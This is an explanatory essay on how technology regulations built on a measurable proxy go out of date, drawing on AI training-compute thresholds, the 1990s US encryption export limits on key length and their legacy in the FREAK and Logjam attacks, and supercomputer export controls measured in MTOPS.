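# How AI rules built around one threat model go out of date as capabilities change

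## Threat models, proxies and how a rule goes out of date

Governments often regulate a dangerous technology through something they can count or list. Legislatures worried about deliberate epidemics draw up lists of microbes, and agencies worried that their spies won't be able to read foreign messages limit the length of encryption keys. For AI, the usual measure so far has been the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses large-scale risks once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps.

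Measures like these are proxies for a danger that is much harder to measure, and they work only while certain facts hold. A limit on training computation, for example, makes sense as long as more computation is what makes a model more capable. When the facts change but the law doesn't, the rule starts to restrict people who are doing nothing dangerous, miss people who are, or both. Such rules are unusually hard to keep current for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

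### From threat to duty

A technology rule begins with a threat model, an account of who could cause harm, how, and at what point someone could stop them. The threat model implies a dangerous capability, which is what the technology must be able to do for the harm to happen. Officials usually cannot observe that capability directly, so they choose a measurable proxy for it. The trigger is the fact that makes the rule apply, such as exceeding a numerical threshold or being on a list. The duty is what the law then requires of whoever the rule applies to.

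Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, shows all five links. One of its threat models was a person without specialist training who uses a model to build a biological or chemical weapon; the order's wording was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts". The dangerous capability was giving that help. The proxy was training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, on the reasoning that the largest training runs produce the most capable models. The trigger was 10²⁶ operations. A developer whose model exceeded that threshold had to notify the government, report how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

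Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out much the same chain as five questions for policymakers, about risks, models, metrics, thresholds and requirements. They favour compute thresholds, but call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because it is linked to risk through a series of imperfect correlations. More compute correlates with lower loss (fewer errors in a model's predictions), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. They would still use compute as a first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an outsider can check it without seeing the model. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) is more cautious, and advises lawmakers to use technical proxies sparingly and to focus on uses and impacts.

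Some crudeness is acceptable in a rule if it makes the rule easier to follow. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour exists to promote safe driving. Some driving above 55 is safe and some driving below it is dangerous, but "drive safely" is a much harder rule to obey or enforce. Schauer calls the two errors over-inclusion (catching what is harmless) and under-inclusion (missing what is dangerous). Nearly every rule that uses a proxy has some of both from the start, so their presence alone doesn't show that a rule is out of date.

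### What counts as going out of date

People have long complained that technology changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can respond, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Delphi study (a survey of experts over several rounds) on the future of European AI policy. Most respondents expected AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it in the next decade. One disagreed, calling the lag "an old argument and not universally true" and arguing that some laws set out values that new technologies have to meet and do not depend on any particular technology.

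The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses makes a more basic objection in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), pointing out that people who say law fails to keep up seldom define what keeping up would be, and that most inventions need no new law. Killing someone with a newly designed device, for example, is still murder. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Bennett Moses sorts the real difficulties into four types. A new technology may need a special law; it may be unclear how an old law applies to it; an old law may cover too much or too little; or the premise of an old law may no longer hold.

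Brownsword (2019), in *The Regulation of New Technologies in Professional Service Sectors*, uses the term "regulatory connection" for the task of attaching law to a technology and keeping it attached as the technology and its uses develop. People who face penalties reasonably expect precise wording, but the more precisely drafters describe the current state of a technology, the sooner their wording stops fitting it. Brownsword and Goodwin (2012), in *Regulatory connection II*, describe the ideal as regulation that binds to a technology and evolves with it, but they know of no approach that guarantees this.

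For a rule with a trigger, let D be the set of cases that are dangerous in light of the rule's purpose, and T the set of cases that set off the trigger. Under-inclusion is the set of cases in D but not in T, and over-inclusion is the set of cases in T but not in D. A rule ages when either set grows because the technology, its users or its surroundings have changed since the rule was adopted, while the rule's text and purpose have not. The dangerous cases that no longer set off the trigger are the rule's blind spot. A rule can age in four ways.

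**The proxy stops tracking the capability.** Better training methods let a developer reach the same level of skill with less compute, so a compute threshold no longer corresponds to the level of skill it did when it was set. Bennett Moses describes an earlier case from the law of evidence. American courts would admit a business record without hearing from its author only if, among other things, it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computerised systems constantly update their records and discard the originals, and a print-out made for trial is not an original either. Ordinary business records kept on computer therefore did not qualify until many courts changed the rule.

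**The main threat changes.** The proxy may track its original target as well as ever, but most of the harm now comes from something else. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress imposed a royalty on digital recording equipment because it expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes. The Act's definitions left out music stored on computer hard drives, and people then began copying music with computers. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court found that the Act did not cover the device, though it conceded that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act". *The Governance Misspecification Problem* puts the time from enactment to obsolescence at less than six years. A rule written only to address help with biological weapons would go out of date in the same way if cyberattacks became the worst damage from AI.

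**The dangerous actors change.** Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10²⁶-operation training run costs about $70 million, which limits such runs to rich organisations. That price falls as chips improve. A model is no more dangerous because it was cheaper to train, but many more people can make one, and some of them may have no safety staff or may mean harm. A duty to file reports suits a handful of large companies but does little about a group that doesn't intend to report. The people who misuse finished models can also become more numerous, more able or more willing for reasons unrelated to AI.

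**The danger arises at another moment or place.** A threshold on training compute assumes that a model gets its abilities during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers can now improve performance by using more compute at inference, when the model is answering or acting, which may undermine such thresholds. The best place to prevent harm also moved on nineteenth-century railways. American courts made railway workers bear the risk of accidents at work, partly on the theory that workers were in the best position to avoid them. Air brakes and automatic couplers then gave much of that power to the companies that bought the freight cars, but the companies had little incentive to use it. Bennett Moses reports that only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars in 1890 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress required certain safety equipment and barred railways without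 it from arguing that their workers had accepted the risk.

Real cases often combine these causes. A better training method lowers the compute that a capability needs, and it also brings the capability within reach of poorer actors. The causes are still worth separating because they need different fixes. Lowering a compute threshold can restore an outdated proxy, but it won't get people to report if they refuse to. A training-compute threshold also doesn't measure what happens at inference.

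### Failures that look like ageing

Some rules were badly drafted from the start. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding one's authorised access. Read literally, this covers sharing a password with a partner or looking at social media at work, and prosecutors charged people for breaking a website's terms of service before the courts narrowed the reading. Computers were already well established when Congress introduced the provision's current wording in 1996, so the problem did not come from a later invention. Bennett Moses also distinguishes mistakes like this from problems that arise when technology changes. In the second case, critics can accuse lawmakers of responding slowly, but not necessarily of having made a mistake at the outset.

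Evasion differs from these cases because someone deliberately designs around the rule. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union designed a missile to fit that wording. It entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a full circuit, so it was legal if an object is not "in orbit" until it has gone round once. Bennett Moses uses intent to separate such cases from other technological change. A tax lawyer's new loophole is meant to defeat the tax rules, whereas nobody built railways to escape property law. Heim and Koessler say something similar about compute. They treat improvements in training efficiency as natural progress, and point out that a developer who only cuts compute without changing the method ends up with a weaker model.

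Once everyone knows what triggers a rule, it becomes harder to tell ageing from evasion. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* starts from the premise that metrics become less reliable when people optimise for them, as when developers organise their work around scores on public tests. A company might invent an efficient training method to save money and later rely on it to stay just under a legal threshold, and outsiders will seldom know which motive mattered more. A workable test is to ask whether the gap would have opened even if nobody had been trying to dodge the rule. For training efficiency it clearly would have, since using less compute saves money whether or not a law exists.

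Finally, weak enforcement leaves a rule's line where it should be. Brownsword treats it as a separate challenge from connection, with drivers who use their phones at the wheel as one example. The cause may be a regulator without the expertise or staff to check, an industry that resists, or interference from abroad. Bennett Moses does count it as obsolescence when a new technology makes a law much harder to enforce, as radar detectors do for speed limits. Measured by the two errors, though, radar detectors don't make a speed limit out of date, because the same driving is over the limit as before and the police only catch less of it.

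### One threshold, two errors

A small model shows how fast ageing can go. Suppose a lawmaker sets a threshold at exactly the training compute that some dangerous capability needs, in a year when the largest training runs just reach that level. From then on, better methods cut the compute that the capability needs threefold every year, while the largest runs grow fourfold. These are assumed round numbers, though measured rates are not far off: Heim and Koessler give about fourfold a year for the growth of training runs, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. With the threshold as the unit:

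| Years since adoption | Compute the capability needs | Compute of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 16 |
| 3 | 1/27 | 64 |

After three years, a developer can build a model with the dangerous capability using 1/27 (less than 4%) of the compute that would trigger any duty. Models trained with anywhere from that amount up to the threshold can therefore have the capability without triggering a duty.

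Growth in the largest training runs makes a compute threshold over-inclusive only if some of those runs produce harmless models, such as one that only forecasts the weather. If every large run produced a model with the dangerous capability, the rule would be right to catch them all. Suppose that one large run in five produces a harmless model, and that the number of models above the threshold rises from 5 to 100 as bigger runs become routine. The number of harmless models the rule catches then rises from 1 to 20. Officials read twenty pointless reports and receive none on the dangerous models below the threshold. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that even a well-drawn compute threshold will soon catch both too much and too little.

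Changing the threshold cannot fix both errors. Lowering it to 1/27 closes the blind spot, but the rule then also covers many small, harmless models and the universities and start-ups that train them. Raising it to 64 stops nearly all the pointless reports, but developers can then build the dangerous capability at any level from 1/27 up to 64, a more than 1,700-fold range, without telling anyone.

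The model oversimplifies by assuming that a given capability stays equally dangerous forever. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. Defenders may benefit from the same models as much as attackers do, and institutions may learn to cope, in which case a capability that was alarming in the first year is less so in the third. The threshold could then fall more slowly, stay the same or even rise. It would also need to fall more slowly if training methods improved more slowly. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, it would still be at about 30% of the threshold after three years.

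### Asking the drafters

One way to test whether a rule has gone out of date is to ask whether the people who wrote it, with the same aims but knowing today's facts, would draw the line in the same place. Bennett Moses reasons this way about "no vehicles in the park", a rule that the philosopher H.L.A. Hart made famous. If silent, clean cars that bounced harmlessly off whatever they hit had existed when the rule was made, along with noisy cars that flew over the park without ever entering it, the people who wrote the rule might well have worded it differently.

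The test should also ask whether the line made sense given the facts at the time. The hacking law's line did not, but the line in a California statute of 1872 did. The statute conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife was the father of her child, unless he was impotent. At the time, impotence and living apart were perhaps the only obvious signs that a husband could not be the father. Courts could use blood tests as evidence from the 1930s, and California changed the rule to allow for them in 1980. The drafters would probably have written a different rule if they had known about blood tests.

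The drafters of the presumption of paternity would only probably have changed it if they had had a perfect test, because they may have wanted more than the truth about paternity. The presumption also protected marriages, and the children in them, from a husband's doubts, and a legislator who cared most about that might keep the rule even with such a test. This is the serious objection to asking what drafters would have done. Drafters often have several purposes, which differ from one drafter to another. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* allows that the real purpose of a rule may be a weighted mixture that no one can fully spell out. Bennett Moses adds that a legislature's text may be a compromise. The Audio Home Recording Act settled a long fight between record companies, which held that home taping was illegal, and equipment makers, which defended it. The Act made home taping lawful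 and put a royalty on digital equipment. If legislators had known about the Rio, one on the record companies' side would have extended the royalty to it, while one on the manufacturers' side might have been content with the Act as it stood.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. In the three-year model, it should fall towards 1/27 if the aim is to catch every AI model above a fixed level of danger, and rise towards 64 if the aim is to keep watch on the most advanced models, whatever their capabilities. Heim and Koessler read the EU's AI Act as having the second aim, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A legislator who mainly wanted to spare small companies would also raise the threshold as computing got cheaper.

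So anyone who says a rule is out of date has to say for which purpose, and where the text doesn't make the purpose clear, the test has to be run once for each plausible one. Executive Order 14110 made this easier than most rules do because it listed the dangers it was meant to address, including weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Even without such a list, the tests can agree that a rule should change. In the three-year model, all of these drafters would move the threshold from 1, though they would disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

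## Encryption export controls: a limit on key length

During the Cold War, the United States restricted exports of encryption to keep foreign governments from using American products to hide their messages from American intelligence. The restrictions affected few companies at first. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, dominated the field until the 1970s. The most advanced methods were secret and the commercial market was small. American law treated encryption as a munition, and until 1983 a company needed a State Department licence for each export.

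By the early 1990s, software companies wanted to build encryption into ordinary products and sell them worldwide. In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that mass-market software could come off the munitions list if it used the RC2 or RC4 encryption method with a 40-bit key. (A key is the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt a message, and its length is measured in binary digits, or bits.) The government would review such a product once, and the company could then usually sell it abroad without further approval. Most products with longer keys remained munitions and needed a State Department licence for export. The department had no deadline for deciding and could refuse a licence on broad grounds, and no court could review its decision.

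The threat model was a foreign state or other intelligence target whose messages the NSA wanted to read. The dangerous capability was encryption that the NSA could not break. The rules used key length as a proxy for that capability, and exporting a product with a key longer than 40 bits required a licence.

### What sixteen bits are worth

An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try keys one by one until one works, which is called a brute-force search. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and on average the attacker has to try half of them. Each extra bit doubles the work. Officials could read key length off a product's specification, which made it a convenient proxy for how hard the encryption was to break.

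However, key length sets only an upper limit on strength. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) treated length as a measure of strength but warned that cryptographers regard this as a "rash assumption", because an encryption method may have an unpublished shortcut for breaking it. Products can also fail to use the full key length they support. When the National Research Council reviewed manuals for foreign encryption products, it found a British product that let users choose a single-character key.

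The main alternative to 40-bit keys was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM and the NSA had developed in the 1970s and the government had adopted for its own sensitive but unclassified data. DES has a 56-bit key. The 16 additional bits multiply the work of trying every key by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a computer that needs a week to try every 40-bit key would need more than 1,250 years to try every 56-bit one. Blaze and colleagues used the rule of thumb that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. At that rate, hardware progress offsets one additional bit every 18 months and would take 24 years to offset all 16.

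Those 24 years assume that the attacker keeps spending the same amount on the same kind of machine. A brute-force search splits perfectly between machines, so twice as many chips find the key in half the time. Better-suited chips help even more. By the estimates of Blaze and colleagues, a $200 programmable chip tested keys 1,000 times as fast as a personal computer at a tenth of the price. That is 10,000 times as much searching per dollar, or about 20 years of ordinary hardware progress. A chip designed for nothing but testing keys would be worth roughly another ten. An attacker who could afford to design one would gain more than DES's extra 16 bits had added. They estimated the average time to find a key in late 1995 as follows:

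| Attacker's budget | Hardware | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | Programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years |
| $10,000 | Programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| $300,000 | Programmable chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
| $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

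### What the agencies stood to lose

The National Research Council looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit, found none, and thought the number was most likely a political compromise. But the intelligence agencies had a serious reason to want short keys, which the table helps explain. An agency with $10 million of custom chips could find the keys to about 17 million 40-bit messages a day, but to only 240 messages with 56-bit keys. At 56 bits, it could still read a message it already knew was important, but it could no longer open messages in bulk to find the important ones.

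Much intelligence work depended on that kind of sorting, with agencies picking out items of interest from huge volumes of mostly unencrypted traffic. The National Research Council warned that if most of this traffic were encrypted, even with 40-bit keys, selection would become "vastly more difficult". It thought that raising the export limit to 56 bits wouldn't make selection much harder than that, but that agencies would probably decrypt fewer of the messages they selected.

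Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would spread and that they would lose access in the long run, but they wanted to delay it. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world. More than half of all information technology sales came from the United States, and very few foreign companies offered general products with encryption built in. People could download free encryption programs, but these were less convenient and came with little support, and large companies seldom relied on them. The controls therefore had the most effect on people who used whatever encryption came with their software.

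From the start, the controls had little effect on the most important targets. Major powers designed their own encryption, some of it practically unbreakable, and a limit on American exports could not weaken it. It is also hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused, since few people used encryption inside the United States either, where anyone could legally buy it.

Besides limiting keys to 40 bits, the controls were meant to let government agencies learn in detail how American products worked and influence their design. Any company that wanted to export encryption had to show its product to the government first.

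### Breaking the keys

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, broke a message encrypted with 40-bit RC4. The message was an order to the online shop of the browser maker Netscape, with an invented name and address. Doligez used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three French institutions, and found the key in eight days after trying slightly more than half the possible keys. Blaze and colleagues estimated that a French attack on Netscape's encryption, run on a school's idle computers, cost nothing. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same as Doligez, also in eight days, with one $83,000 graphics computer. It tested more than 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try them all.

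DES lasted slightly longer. RSA Laboratories offered prizes for decrypting DES messages, and volunteers won the first two contests by linking their computers over the internet. According to O'Reilly, a technical publisher, the teams had up to 22,000 members and more than 50,000 processors. Their best time was 39 days.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, then built a machine solely to search for DES keys, in less than a year and for less than $250,000. On July 15, 1998, after 56 hours, the machine found the key to the next contest message, which read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys". The EFF gave the machine's speed as 88 billion keys a second, while an account on the website of the chip company Rambus gives 92 billion, from more than 37,000 search units working in parallel.

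The machine was somewhat lucky to find the right key after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. At 88 billion keys a second, a full search would have taken nine and a half days, and an average one nearly five. Both are much slower than the three hours that Blaze and colleagues had estimated for $300,000 of custom chips, though faster than the 19 days they estimated for programmable chips. But most of the budget went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have cost less than half as much. In January 1999, according to EFF (1999), the machine and a worldwide network of volunteers together tested 240 billion keys a second and broke another DES message in just under 23 hours.

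### How long should a key be?

Experts had given the government two different answers in 1996, mainly because they had asked different questions. Blaze and colleagues, seven cryptographers and computer scientists, asked what would protect a company's data from the richest attackers, including intelligence agencies. They recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection then. Because data often has to stay secret for decades, they added 14 bits to cover 20 years of hardware progress and rounded up to 90. They also pointed out that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than with a 40-bit one, so companies had almost no technical reason to choose the weaker protection. Anyone can check the paper's arithmetic, although the meeting behind it was funded by the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that had testified to Congress about sales lost to the controls.

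The National Research Council weighed the needs of businesses against those of the agencies and recommended relaxing the controls without ending them. It said companies should be able to export 56-bit DES as easily as they could then export 40-bit products, and the government should raise the limit periodically as technology improved. Under its proposal, approved foreign customers could have longer keys if they agreed to hand over decrypted messages in response to a lawful request. The council thought this would "buy time" for the agencies to adapt. According to American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption*, the Clinton administration responded coolly even to the 56-bit proposal.

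The council also predicted that DES would be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only the best-funded and most motivated organisations could sustain a brute-force attack on it. The EFF built its machine two years later. In the council's defence, it was thinking mostly of dishonest employees and small groups of outsiders, and a machine that takes days over each key is too slow to read everyone's mail. But a medium-sized company or a criminal gang could afford $250,000. The council had applied the 18-month doubling to DES and seen that it would need a successor, but underestimated how soon someone would build special hardware.

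Regular increases would have kept the limit in line with hardware, but they would have been small. Adding one bit every 18 months to keep the NSA's work constant would have raised the 1992 limit of 40 bits to about 45 bits in 2000. Companies wanted 56 or 128. They were asking the government to give more weight to a different danger rather than to correct for faster computers.

### Online commerce and a different threat

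The original rules let products designed only for banking or money transactions use encryption of any strength, because officials recognised that the financial system needed it. At the time, banks and similar firms were the main customers for encryption. The internet then created the same need among shops, manufacturers and ordinary customers. The National Research Council expected that routine messages between businesses would increasingly contain payment details, and that links between non-financial companies might become as important as banking networks.

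The threat now also included thieves and foreign spies reading the messages of American companies and their customers, which short keys made easier. The limit was introduced to protect national security from one threat, but it was now adding to another.

The export limit also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law limited key length. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser with keys of up to 128 bits, but used shorter keys in the version people could download, because foreigners could download it too. Far more Americans used the download. Microsoft shipped its Windows NT 4 operating system worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American users could install a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected that many would not. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and marketing and supporting two versions of a product was expensive,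 so many companies sold only the weak version.

### From a length limit to a review

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered most encryption moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Export Administration published the rules on December 30 in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Mass-market products with 40-bit keys could qualify for a seven-day review. Companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to develop or sell encryption with key recovery, which lets officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. They had to submit a business plan and show progress every six months, and the permission would expire at the end of 1998.

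This was more a bargain than an update to the proxy, because the government was using the limit to get companies to build its replacement, key recovery. Key recovery would have given the agencies access to messages regardless of key length, so if it had become common, key length would hardly have mattered to them.

The government gave up the bargain two years later. In September 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration (1998) allowed exports of encryption with keys of any length to banks in specified countries. On December 31 the bureau's *Encryption Items* (1998) stopped requiring key-recovery plans for exports of 56-bit products. It also allowed keys of any length for foreign subsidiaries of American companies and, in listed countries, for insurers, health organisations and online merchants. The merchants could use the encryption only for buying and selling, not for general messaging. For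 a year, a product that could be sent to a Swedish hospital without a licence could still need one for export to a Swedish car maker.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) removed most of these distinctions on January 14, 2000. After a technical review, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to any non-government user, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. They could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments. Companies could start exporting to non-government users 30 days after submitting a complete application, unless the bureau objected. Most of the remaining licences were for sales of non-retail products to governments, which was close to the original threat model. The review also let the government continue to see how products worked, which was the controls' second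 purpose.

Key length remained in the rules. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, had agreed to free mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits and other products with keys of up to 56, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). The January rule kept those numbers as the limits for lighter treatment. By October, companies could classify products within the limits themselves and notify the government. A badly set limit now meant some extra paperwork for a company, whereas earlier it could have kept the company out of a foreign market.

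### Why the government gave way

About four and a half years passed between the French break of a 40-bit key and the January 2000 rule. The public demonstrations clearly mattered, since after 1995 nobody could plausibly tell a customer that 40 bits were safe. The timing also fits, as the government announced its 1998 changes on September 16, two months after the EFF's machine found its key. But the 56-bit policy was due to expire that December, so officials would have had to make a decision anyway. And the weakness of DES was not by itself a reason for the agencies to allow stronger encryption, because they preferred exported encryption to be breakable.

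Industry complained loudly about lost sales, but its claims were hard to verify. The Software Publishers Association cited known losses of $160 million in 1993, while another group projected that $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of computer systems could be at risk in 2000. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Foreign customers who turned down an American product often didn't say whether the reason was its encryption or its price. Still, even the lowest estimates came to a few hundred million dollars a year, and the council expected the figure to grow.

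Both sides could find support in the evidence on foreign supply. By March 1996 the company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. A government study published that January found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign maker. Most of the foreign products were separate security programs, which were less of a substitute for a browser or office program with built-in encryption. At first the government refused to take foreign supply into account. Clinton's 1996 order stated that encryption exports could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad, and exempted encryption from the usual procedures for considering foreign availability.

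By 2000 officials were openly citing foreign competition. In the January rule, the government promised to protect American exporters if the European Union let encryption move freely among its members and other countries. The EU did so, and in October the United States dropped the 30-day wait for exports to the EU and eight other countries. The Commerce Department's question-and-answer page, *Encryption Policy* (2000), explained that the new rule followed the European one to keep American industry competitive, and also mentioned market demand and advances in technology.

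The courts put pressure on a narrower part of the policy, the limits on publishing source code, which is the text that programmers write. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued in February 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program. In April 1996 a federal judge held that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment. The December 1996 rule left printed source code free but controlled the same code on a disk. The Bureau of Export Administration argued that it controlled encryption software for what it could do, not for any ideas it expressed. The January 2000 rule then let people publish source code online without a review if they charged no licence fee for products made with it and sent the bureau a copy or the web address. The bureau cited the growth of open-source software as a reason and did not mention the lawsuit. Even if the lawsuit influenced that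 change, it doesn't explain why companies could also sell finished products with long keys.

The best-supported of these explanations is commercial demand combined with the prospect of European competition. Officials gave those reasons, and the order of the changes fits them. The government relaxed the rules for banks and online merchants first, and for everyone else when Europe was about to open its market. The demonstrations refuted the argument that short keys were enough for customers. The agencies had argued for a delay, which they had already had by 2000.

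### Export keys in 2015

After the limit was repealed, it remained in software that companies had written to comply with it. A browser and a web server begin a secure connection by agreeing on which encryption methods to use. In the 1990s programmers included weak "export" methods among the options. These used short keys both for encrypting messages and for the step in which the two computers agree on a shared secret. That step uses public-key encryption, which needs much longer keys than message encryption does because attackers can break it without trying every possible key. The State Department had capped public keys at 512 bits as a condition of the 40-bit agreement in 1992, and published the condition in a newsletter.

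In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack on connections that used RSA, a common public-key method. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server altered the browser's opening message so that it requested export encryption. If the server still supported it, the server sent back a 512-bit key. The browser should have rejected the key because it had not requested one, but a bug made some browsers accept it. The attacker could then work out the server's private key and impersonate the website. eWeek's *FREAK Attacks SSL/TLS Security, Putting Apple, Android Users at Risk* named Apple's Safari and Google's Android browser among the affected browsers.

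Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography*, put the cost of breaking one of these keys at $100. On March 3, 2015, 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export RSA keys. A week later the share was 6.5%, and by March 25, 2016, it was 1.8%. The speed of the drop suggests that few sites still needed the old option. Their operators had probably never had a reason to look for it, because a server that offers both an obsolete method and a modern one works normally until someone attacks it.

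The Logjam attack, which followed later in 2015, used a similar trick against Diffie-Hellman, another way for two computers to agree on a secret. This time the flaw was in the secure-connection protocol itself. Adrian, Halderman and colleagues found that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable. Diffie-Hellman depends on a large prime number that many servers can share, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. The researchers spent a week on calculations for a prime of that size, after which breaking each connection that used it took about a minute. In response, the major browsers began rejecting primes this short.

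## Export limits on computers and AI chips

The bureau that relaxed the encryption rules, called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) since 2002, also controlled exports of fast computers and now controls exports of AI chips. Officials needed a number to decide which computers were too powerful to export, and they have had to replace it several times, even though hardware seems easier to control than software because it can't be downloaded.

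### A speed limit for supercomputers

In the 1990s, the threat model was a foreign government using a supercomputer to design nuclear weapons, missiles, submarines or aircraft. Only a few companies could build such machines, so refusing to sell them seemed a workable way to withhold the capability. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes the limits as meant to keep a military advantage and slow the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

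The proxy was a composite estimate of a computer's maximum speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and adjusted for the length of the numbers the computer worked on. Officials could calculate it from the computer's design without running the machine.

In January 1996 the government raised the limits and sorted countries into four tiers, as GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes. Exporters needed no licence for tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan. For tier 2, which covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe, they needed one only above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. Buyers in tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could get almost nothing. The limits for tier 3 rose as follows:

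| Date announced or in force | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new measure) | 0.75 weighted teraflops |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months on average. It stayed the same for the first three and a half years, then rose in five steps over the next two and a half.

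Officials set the limits mostly according to which computers would soon be widely available. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to reach that point within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. GAO objected that the law also required the president to consider military uses. A 1998 study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Patrick Homer had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them above the previous limit of 20,000. The president's report to Congress discussed only 22. In May 2000, GAO had testified that the government had never clearly stated which security interests the limits protected. Without such a statement, there was no way to judge whether 28,000 was too high or too low.

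The case for following the market came largely from *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford study by Goodman, Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. They argued that a limit is useful only if some dangerous application needs more computing than buyers can get without permission. Computers become hard to control when they are small and cheap, sell in large numbers through dealers, and let customers add processors later. The study predicted that machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be hard to control by 1997, and that figure became the civilian limit for tier 3.

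GAO, which called the study a key element in the 1996 decision, disputed its evidence. It found in 1998 that tier 3 countries could not get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, and that American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors there. The two were partly addressing different questions, since the Stanford study examined whether the United States could keep track of its own widely sold machines and GAO examined whether anyone else sold equivalents. If GAO was right, the 1996 revision came too early rather than too late.

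### Clusters of ordinary computers

Clustering, which links ordinary computers over a network to work on one problem, made much of this dispute irrelevant. In May 1999 a Commerce Department advisory committee reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed this the following February. The fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 was rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. The ratings of about 20 such processors add up to 70,000 MTOPS, though each processor was far below the limit of 28,000.

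Buyers in tier 3 countries already knew how to build computer clusters. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India. Another Indian facility advertised its own cluster design while it was on the Commerce Department's list of buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes.

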